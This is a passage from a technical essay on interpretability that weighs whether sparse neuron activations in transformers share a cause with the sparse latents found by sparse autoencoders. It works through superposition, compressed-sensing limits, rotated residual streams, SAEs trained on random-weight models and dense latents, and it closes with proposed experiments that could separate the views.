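The sum on the right is the error from interference. A negative overlap adds nothing to it, and a negative bias also cancels small positive overlaps. The bias makes the output for the present feature too low, but the network can correct this with larger weights.

The pentagon that their network learned for five features in two dimensions shows the effect. Call the features A to E, in order around the pentagon, and give their directions length 1. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and the others have −0.81. A bias of −0.31 gives these readouts:

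| Features present | Before bias and ReLU (A to E) | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The readout is correct when A is present alone or with B. When A and C are present, it misses both and wrongly detects B. Such errors are rare when features are sparse, because A and C then seldom occur together.

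The bias also makes the readout units sparse. When A is present alone, one of the five units is active with the bias, and three are active without it. If MLP neurons play the same role in a transformer, sparse features would lead to sparse neurons, and the negative pre-activations would block interference.

### What this predicts about the number of active neurons

Suppose an average of $K$ features are active on a token, each activates $s$ neurons, and features that are active together rarely share neurons. If interference activates no others, the activation ratio is about

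$$r\approx\frac{K\,s}{d_{\text{ff}}} .$$

Sparse features therefore predict sparse neurons only if $s$ is small. In the random layer without a bias, $s$ is 1,536, so a single feature activates half the neurons. Even if all the conditions hold, the number of active neurons determines only the product $Ks$. The 83 active neurons of an average T5-Base layer could represent 83 features with one neuron each, or about eight features with ten neurons each.

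Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks that do need their hidden ReLU, to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Since $|f|=\mathrm{ReLU}(f)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-f)$, it takes two neurons to compute one absolute value exactly, and a nonzero feature activates one of them. When features were dense, each neuron responded to a single feature, so about half the neurons must have been active on any input. This was still true of each neuron when each feature was present 30% of the time, which implies an activation ratio of about 15%. In this range, neuron sparsity follows directly from feature sparsity.

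The link between neuron sparsity and feature sparsity weakens as features become rarer, because each neuron then represents several features. When each feature was present on 0.1% of inputs, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. Superposition thus makes neurons active more often than the features they represent.

A smaller network shows the size of this gap. It had five neurons and ten features, and when the features were rare enough, it represented each one with a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them. If each feature is present on 4% of inputs, independently of the others, and activates both of its neurons, a neuron is active on

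$$1-0.96^4\approx15\%$$

of inputs, nearly four times as often as a feature. Packing more features into the same neurons would raise this figure further. A very low activation ratio is therefore not a sign of strong superposition. For a given set of features, it is more likely with little superposition.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that the gap matters because an ordinary network computes every neuron, active or not. If inactive neurons required no computation, a network could replace a polysemantic neuron with one neuron per feature and use about the same amount of computation. They predict less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which skip most of their neurons, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this. The closest experiment Shi and colleagues describe split neurons into several with fewer weights each, keeping the total number of nonzero weights fixed. On logic tasks,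 the neurons became less polysemantic and accuracy rose, though random splits worked nearly as well.

### How many features can be active at once?

Superposition only works if few features are active together, and compressed sensing gives an idea of how few. This branch of mathematics studies how to recover a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. Here the sparse vector is $f$, with $k$ nonzero entries out of $N$, and the measurements are the $m$ coordinates of $x$. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) proves that if the measurements are random, recovery succeeds with high probability when

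$$m\;\ge\;2k\ln\frac{N}{k}+\frac54k+1 .$$

The method is to search all the feature vectors that would produce $x$ for the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

T5-Base's token vectors have 768 coordinates. If they represent 100,000 features in random directions, $k=46$ gives

$$2\times46\times\ln(2{,}174)+57.5+1\approx765,$$

so 46 features can be active at once. With a million features, the number falls only to 35. These figures are guarantees, not upper limits, but the width that recovery requires grows in the same way, as $k\ln(N/k)$.

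If each feature is present on a fixed share of tokens, adding features also increases the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of features the formula allows then grows only in proportion to the width. For example, if each feature is present on 0.1% of tokens, the formula allows about 51,000 features in 768 dimensions, with 51 active on average.

A neuron can't carry out the search that this guarantee requires, because it only computes one dot product, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Suppose every active feature has a strength of 1, and a neuron detects a feature when the dot product exceeds 0.5. With random directions, the interference from $k$ active features has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/m}$. For $k=46$ this is 0.24, so about 2% of absent features exceed the threshold, or about 2,000 false detections among 100,000 features. For $k=10$ it is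 0.11, and the expected number of false detections is below one. A single layer of neurons could recover about ten active features in this example, instead of 46.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves more general results for this type of readout. For random combinations of features and well-spread directions, the number of features active at once can grow almost in proportion to the width $m$, as $m/\log N$. Their bias is close to −0.5 when the features are sparse and their directions have length 1 and sum to zero.

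If the readout has to work for every combination, the number of active features can grow only as about $\sqrt m$. In one example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, there are 50 features in 25 dimensions, and every pair of directions has a dot product of 1/7 or −1/7. With three features active, the readout is at most 3/7 for an absent feature and at least 5/7 for a present one, so a threshold can always separate them. With four active, both readouts can be 4/7. But they also show a particular combination of six active features that a bias of −6/7 separates correctly.

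*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves a similar limit for linear readouts that must work for every combination of features. The width must grow almost as the square of the number of active features. Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout hardly changes this.

These results support a separate argument for sparse features that doesn't use the number of active neurons. A network that represents far more features than it has dimensions can read them reliably only if few are active at once. The argument depends on how many features the network represents and how accurately it needs to read them, and neither is known for a trained transformer.

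### Sparsity depends on the choice of axes

L0 counts nonzero coordinates, so it depends on the choice of axes. The vector $(1,0)$ has an L0 of 1. Rotating it by 45° gives $(0.71,\,0.71)$, which has the same length but an L0 of 2. Similarly, rotating two features away from the axes of two neurons makes both neurons polysemantic without any superposition.

In an MLP's hidden layer, the activation function singles out the neuron axes because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns the pre-activations $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate the pre-activations by 45°, they become $(1.41,\,0)$. ReLU leaves this vector unchanged, and rotating it back gives $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$. The entry-by-entry multiplication in a gated layer has a similar effect.

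Counting active neurons measures the activation vector's sparsity along the neurons' axes, while counting active features measures it along the features' directions. The neurons' axes are special, but features need not lie along them. When they don't, one count can be low while the other is high.

### The residual stream has no ReLU of its own

Researchers train many SAEs on the residual stream, the vector that carries each token's information from one layer to the next. Each layer multiplies this vector by a weight matrix and adds its output back to the stream. No ReLU acts on the stream itself, so zeros in an MLP layer do not produce zeros in the stream. If 70 neurons are active, the layer adds a sum of 70 output vectors, each normally with nonzero values in every coordinate.

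Sparse neurons do guarantee one kind of sparse description, since the layer's output is a sum of a few vectors $v_i$ from a stock of 3,072, whether or not those vectors correspond to meaningful features. If the vectors pointed in random directions, the recovery formula would guarantee that the active neurons can be identified from the output when there are at most 93 of them, slightly more than T5-Base's average of 83. But the residual stream adds up the outputs of many layers. Twelve layers with 83 active neurons each contribute about 1,000 vectors from a stock of 36,864, and for a stock of that size the formula guarantees recovery of at most 53. The attention layers add further vectors. The sparsity of each layer's neurons therefore does not ensure that the residual stream has a recoverable sparse description.

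The coordinates of the residual stream are also largely arbitrary. Suppose we multiply $x$ by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ and replace every $k_i$ with $Qk_i$ and every $v_i$ with $Qv_i$. Because $Q$ preserves dot products,

$$\sum_i\sigma\big((Qk_i)\cdot(Qx)\big)\,Qv_i=Q\sum_i\sigma(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i .$$

Every neuron has the same activation as before, and the output is rotated in the same way as the input. *QuaRot* (2024) sketches how to extend the rotation through a whole transformer without changing its predictions. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that standard layer normalization is an exception, because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which depends on the axes. A common variant, RMSNorm, avoids this problem because it only rescales the vector.

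In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested the idea on a 200-million-parameter language model with a version of RMSNorm. Random rotations changed its loss less than a different random initialization did, but the original axes were still unusual because a few coordinates had very large values. In a typical layer of the standard model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once. A random rotation reduced the measured heaviness of the coordinates' tails to almost exactly that of a normal distribution.

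The large coordinates do not seem to serve a purpose. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed just as well, and the heavy tails disappeared from the stream. The researchers suspect that Adam causes the heavy tails, because it rescales the update of each weight separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that rotating a network's parameters, training it and undoing the rotation gives the same model as ordinary training with SGD, but not with Adam.

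An SAE on the residual stream therefore has to learn its own directions, and its zeros come from its own ReLU and sparsity penalty. These directions can be similar across models even when the coordinates differ. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that the residual streams of independently trained small transformers differ by an essentially random rotation. A single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, was enough to transfer an SAE's dictionary from one model to another.

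## Does the evidence tie sparse neurons to dictionary learning?

Sparse neurons and the sparse latents of dictionary learning seem to have mostly different causes, though a common cause could explain part of both. Neurons become sparse even when a network trains on random data. Sparse autoencoders find latents that look interpretable even in networks with random weights, and in models whose neurons almost never output exactly zero.

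### Three views of the connection

According to the *sparse-modelling view*, neurons are sparse because the network represents its input with a few features at a time. Li and colleagues take their results as evidence for this view and connect it to 1996 work by Olshausen and Field, who explained the responses of cells in the visual cortex as a sparse representation of natural images.

The view has some mathematical support, because a ReLU layer resembles one step of an algorithm for finding sparse descriptions. Suppose the columns of a matrix $D$ are feature directions, and we want nonnegative strengths $z$ that minimize

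$$\tfrac12\lVert x-Dz\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j .$$

A standard method, proximal gradient descent, starts from $z=0$. With a step size of 1, its first step gives

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top x-\lambda).$$

This step is equivalent to an MLP layer whose neurons have the feature directions as input weights and a bias of $-\lambda$. If a trained layer works this way, its active neurons represent the features it has detected, and few neurons are active because few features are present. The match is only partial because the full algorithm repeats the step many times to remove interference, while an MLP layer performs it once.

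According to the *by-product view*, the sparsity of neurons is unrelated to the sparsity of SAE latents. Training switches neurons off whether or not the data contain features, and SAE latents are sparse because SAE training penalizes or limits their activity. The best evidence for this view comes from Li and colleagues, whose vision transformers became sparse when trained on random pixels. They attribute sparsity to training dynamics but also treat it as a sign of sparse modelling. Both claims can be true only if training dynamics make neurons sparser when the data have sparse features, or if networks learn sparse descriptions through those dynamics.

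On the *common-cause view*, neurons and SAE latents should both be sparse if they are subject to the same interference and respond to it in the same way. A strongly negative pre-activation can block interference, like other noise, in either one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues chose a ReLU encoder for their SAE partly because an MLP layer has a similar form. They worried that a more powerful method might recover features that the model itself can't access. They also cite earlier research in which adding noise during training made neurons easier to interpret.

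The data could be another common cause. Most words are rare, so a neuron or latent that detects a particular word is rarely active.

The sparse-modelling view depends on sparse neurons being more likely in a network with sparse features than in one without them. Suppose the two probabilities were 95% and 10%. Someone who gave sparse features a 50% chance should raise that to 90% on learning that the neurons are sparse. If the probabilities were 95% and 90%, they should raise it only to 51%. These numbers are invented, but the random-pixel experiments suggest that sparse neurons are likely even without sparse features, at least in vision transformers.

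### Active neurons and active latents in the same layer

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of the 512 ReLU neurons in their one-layer transformer, so we can compare neurons and latents in the same layer. Their main SAE had 4,096 latents and was trained on 8 billion activation vectors. The neurons were active far more often than the latents, each of which was typically active on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens.

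Of the 4,096 latents, 168 were dead on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on less than one token in a million. If each of the remaining 3,636 were active on one token in 1,000, the average L0 would be 3.6. The true figure could be much higher, because just 36 latents active on a tenth of the tokens would add another 3.6. The latents were also much more active on average in the automated test, so these data don't give a reliable L0.

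An SAE's L0 also depends on the researchers' choices. A stronger sparsity penalty lowers it, and in a TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ largest latents, the researchers set it directly. In some runs by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, hundreds of latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction error was low. L0 is therefore informative only alongside a measure of reconstruction accuracy.

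The neurons themselves form a dictionary that reconstructs their activations perfectly, with an L0 equal to the number of active neurons. The SAE is sparser but loses information. Replacing the neurons' activations with its reconstruction raised the model's loss by 21% as much as deleting the MLP layer would have. With 131,072 latents, the figure was only 5.5%. Both percentages understate the loss of information, because the model has only one MLP layer and performs very poorly without it.

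The SAE could make this layer much sparser because the layer's neurons were not sparse. In a T5-Base layer with the model's average of 83 active neurons, an SAE could copy each neuron with one latent and reach an average L0 of 83 with no error. An SAE with an L0 of 32 would be only 2.6 times as sparse as the neurons. The sparser a layer's neurons are, the weaker a low L0 is as evidence that the SAE's features differ from the neurons.

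The latents in the one-layer model were not copies of neurons. The direction of a latent for Arabic script had coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude were negative. A negative coefficient means the neuron is less active when the latent is active than it would otherwise be. Negative coefficients are most useful for neurons that are often active, since a neuron at zero can't go lower.

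A comment published with *Towards Monosemanticity* reports that interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found the same spread in a one-layer GELU model. A single neuron accounted well for only 4% of the latents' directions, and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The other 92% were spread over many neurons. Still, the latents' coefficients on the neurons had heavier tails than random directions would produce, so the neurons' axes were not arbitrary.

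This is a problem for the sparse-modelling view, because sparse features lead to sparse neurons only if each feature activates few neurons, and most of these latents involve many. But SAEs may add noise to the directions they learn, which would make those directions look more spread out than the model's real features. Both models also have only one layer, and latents in very sparse layers, such as T5's, might not be spread as widely.

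### How the penalty shapes the latents

An SAE can also find a sparser description than the model uses. Suppose a model represents "the" and "physics text" with two orthogonal directions of length 1, and both features are present at strength 1. If the SAE has a latent for each feature, the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single latent for "'the' in physics text", pointing halfway between the two directions, reconstructs the same vector with a strength of $\sqrt2$, which lowers the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$.

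Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found over a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts in one of their larger dictionaries. They acknowledge that the penalty may have produced some of them, but suspect that the model itself represents some of these combinations of word and context because this allows sharper predictions. A feature for "the" in physics text can favour the particular nouns that follow "the" in physics, whereas adding the separate effects of "the" and "physics text" would favour all words that follow "the" and all words common in physics.

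The number of latents for a topic also depends on the size of the dictionary. A dictionary with 512 latents had one that responded to base64, a way of encoding data as text. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. These distinctions are real, but the smaller dictionary didn't separate them. We therefore can't treat the number of active latents on a token as the number of features the model represents there.

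### SAEs work without sparse neurons

Nanda's model used GELU, so its neurons had almost no exact zeros, yet a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable. SAEs also find interpretable latents in the residual streams of much larger models, such as Gemma 2 2B, whose MLP layers have GELU gates. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) cites similar successes with Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

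These results show that dictionary learning doesn't need neuron activations that are exactly zero. In a ReLU model, each MLP layer adds a sum of relatively few output vectors to the residual stream, which might make the stream easier to describe sparsely. The sum in a GELU model isn't limited to a few vectors, so the latents that dictionary learning finds there must have another source.

Much of the functional sparsity in GELU models could come simply from multiplying the gate by the second factor, so it may be weak evidence for the sparse-modelling view. Supporters of that view could correctly point out that sparse neurons can be a sign of sparse features without being necessary for them, but the sign is less reliable if many networks have sparse features without sparse neurons.

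Some evidence suggests that the latents reflect more than the SAE's penalty. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained two transformers from different random starting points and found that latents were more consistent than neurons across the two models. The median latent in one model had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Some of this agreement could come from the text that both models processed, which is why experiments with random weights are important.

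### SAEs on transformers with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether common measures of SAE quality depend on the model having learned anything. They used the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual streams of five versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
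- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and output matrix;
- the original model before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so that the same word looked different each time.

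Each SAE trained on 100 million tokens of text and had 64 latents for every coordinate of the residual stream. It kept the 32 largest latents on each token, so L0, the number of active latents per token, was the same in all five versions. The comparison therefore concerns the accuracy and interpretability of the latents.

To measure interpretability, the researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to describe each latent from texts that activated it. They then marked tokens in other texts, either correctly (where the latent was active) or incorrectly, and used Llama to judge from the description which marks were correct. The score is the probability that Llama rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

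In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. Reconstruction accuracy showed a similar pattern, with the randomized versions generally closer to the trained model than to the control. The results held when the researchers trained some SAEs on a billion tokens and when they varied the size and L0 of the SAEs on one of the smaller models.

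The structure of text explains how this is possible. Before the first layer, a token's vector is just its embedding. A dictionary with one direction for each item in the vocabulary can describe it perfectly with an L0 of 1. Multiplying a sum of features by any matrix $W$ preserves its sparse description:

$$W\sum_j f_j w_j=\sum_j f_j\,(W w_j).$$

The strengths $f_j$ stay the same when the directions change, so the same few remain nonzero. A transformer's attention and activation functions complicate this, but much of the structure can remain. In the control, each occurrence of a word has a new vector, so there is no fixed set of word directions for the SAE to learn.

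Random layers may also make their inputs easier to describe sparsely, as the experiment with Gaussian noise suggested. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through an untrained two-layer MLP and found that SAEs could describe the outputs more sparsely than the original vectors. The researchers leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

### What training adds to the latents

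Latents from the trained and randomized models differed in a way that the scores did not reflect. Heap and colleagues measured how each latent's activity was distributed over different tokens in the texts that activated it most. Latents in the randomized models tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties.

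Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had found the same difference earlier, by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer. Many of the latents from the shuffled model responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others were active on apparently arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code. In an automated test of how well explanations predicted activity, latents from the shuffled model had a higher median score than those from the trained model, because single-token latents are easy to explain. Among the other latents, those from the trained model scored higher.

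A test of the latents' effects separated the models more clearly. When Claude predicted which output tokens a latent would make more likely, its accuracy was 74% for the trained model and about 50% for the shuffled one, the same as guessing. The SAE is trained on the activations without using the weights that come after them, so its training can't produce a match between what activates a latent and what the latent does. In the trained model, holding the Arabic latent at its maximum value also changed the generated text as expected.

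Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs can capture things a trained model has learned, but they object to treating average interpretability scores as proof that they have. They also discuss a 2024 study of chess models by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or easy to read from the input.

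### How this compares with training on random data

Li and colleagues trained models on data with its structure removed, and Heap and colleagues left the data intact but used untrained models, so the two sets of experiments complement each other.

| Data and weights | Neurons in ReLU models | SAE latents in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Real data, trained weights | Sparse | Easy to explain |
| Random data, trained weights | Still sparse | Scores close to guessing |
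| Real data, random weights | About half active | Easy to explain in larger models |

Neurons become sparse only with training, even if the data is unstructured, whereas dictionary latents can score well on an untrained model as long as the data is structured. The by-product view predicts this difference, which is hard to explain if the same process produces both sparse neurons and high-scoring latents.

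The comparison is inexact. Li and colleagues trained vision transformers on random images, while Heap and colleagues gave random inputs to a language model trained on real text. The two columns also use different measures, counts of zeros for neurons and interpretability scores for latents. Those scores barely distinguish a trained model's more abstract latents from simple word detectors, so the abstract latents could still share a cause with the model's sparse neurons.

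### Latents that are active much of the time

SAE dictionaries often contain latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and researchers have disagreed about whether these represent features or result from faults in SAE training. Because training penalizes frequent activity, these dense latents are better evidence about the model than sparse latents, which may be sparse because of the penalty.

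Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents, which they define as active on more than 10% of tokens, come from the SAE or from the model. They trained an SAE on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B and identified the directions its dense latents covered. After they removed those directions from the model's activations, a new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparse latents, a new SAE still learned many dense latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

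Many dense latents come in pairs that point in almost opposite directions. The simplest explanation is that the model represents a quantity $t$ that can be positive or negative, while a latent can't be negative. The SAE therefore needs one latent for $\max(0,t)$ and another for $\max(0,-t)$. If $t$ is positive on half of tokens and negative on the other half, each latent is active on 50% of tokens, and the pair averages one active latent per token even though the feature is present on every token.

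*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) offers a less favourable explanation for such pairs in GPT-2 Small. It suggests that the less active latent cancels the other's mistakes, since the less active one usually looks uninterpretable. But the densest latents in that model have clear meanings. One becomes more active later in a text and is on for about 40% of tokens, while another becomes more active earlier and is on for about 35%. Position is relevant to every token, so there is no reason to expect it to be a sparse feature.

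Sun and colleagues found several other types in Gemma:

- **Word class.** Some latents in early layers distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
- **Current topic.** Some pairs in the middle layers seem to track which of two topics a passage is discussing, but the topics change from text to text. Pushing the model towards one latent made it continue with the topic that this latent had tracked earlier in the same text. When a language model judged the results using examples from other texts, it found 53% to 80% of them unclear, compared with 2% to 5% using examples from the same text.
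- **Confidence.** Some latents in a late layer affect how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.
- **First letters.** In the same layer, 21 dense latents raise or lower the probability of tokens that start with a particular letter.

The 21 letter latents make up about 20% of the dense latents in that layer, so there are about 105 dense latents in total. Each is active on at least 10% of tokens, so together they contribute at least ten active latents to the average token. They are less than 1% of the dictionary's 16,384 latents, but they can account for a substantial part of its L0.

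Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even so, their results suggest that models represent some properties densely. This weakens the simplest form of the sparse-modelling view, because a low share of active neurons can't mean that all features are sparse. The results are still compatible with a version in which most features are sparse and a few are always relevant.

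### An experiment that would separate the views

The existing results mostly compare neurons in one set of models with latents in another. A decisive experiment would change neuron sparsity deliberately and measure SAE quality in the same models. It could start with pairs of ReLU and SiLU models like those Luo and colleagues trained, which perform about equally well but differ greatly in neuron sparsity.

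The researchers would train SAEs of the same size on both models' residual streams, at several L0 values, and compare how much of each model's performance the reconstructions preserve. Using the residual stream prevents an SAE from scoring well by copying sparse neurons. They would also need to check how abstract the latents are and whether their effects match their descriptions, and repeat the measurements on models with random weights.

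A second comparison would add noise before the MLP layers during training, which made the neurons of small GPT-2-style models much sparser in earlier work. The three views predict different combinations of results:

| Change to the model | Sparse-modelling view | By-product view | Common-cause view |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU instead of ReLU, making neurons denser | SAEs do worse | No change | Little change |
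| Noise during training, making neurons sparser | SAEs do better | No change | SAEs do better |

These predictions follow from strong versions of each view. A fair test would need models with similar losses and noise that resembles interference between features closely enough to trigger the same response.

Measuring SAE quality over the course of the transformer's training would provide another test. ReLU neurons become sparse early, and their sparsity then changes slowly. If SAE quality improved mostly during that early period, the two could share a cause, although many other things also change then. If it kept improving long after neuron sparsity had levelled off, most of the improvement would need a different explanation.

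### Which view each finding favours

| Finding | View it favours |
|---|---|
| Neurons become sparse on random images and labels | By-product, strongly for vision transformers |
| Many rarely active neurons in OPT detect single words | Sparse-modelling, or rare words as a common cause |
| SAEs work on GELU models and residual streams | By-product, since latents don't depend on exact zeros in neurons |
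| Most latents in a one-layer GELU model involve many neurons | By-product, because sparse features then needn't make neurons sparse |
| Latents in random transformers are easy to explain | By-product, with the structure of text as the source of the latents |
| Trained models have more abstract latents with predictable effects | None of the three, though it supports the existence of learned features |
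| Noise during training makes neurons sparser | Common-cause, if interference between features acts like the added noise |
| Some latents stay dense despite the penalty | None decisively, but it counts against a sparse-modelling view in which all features are sparse |
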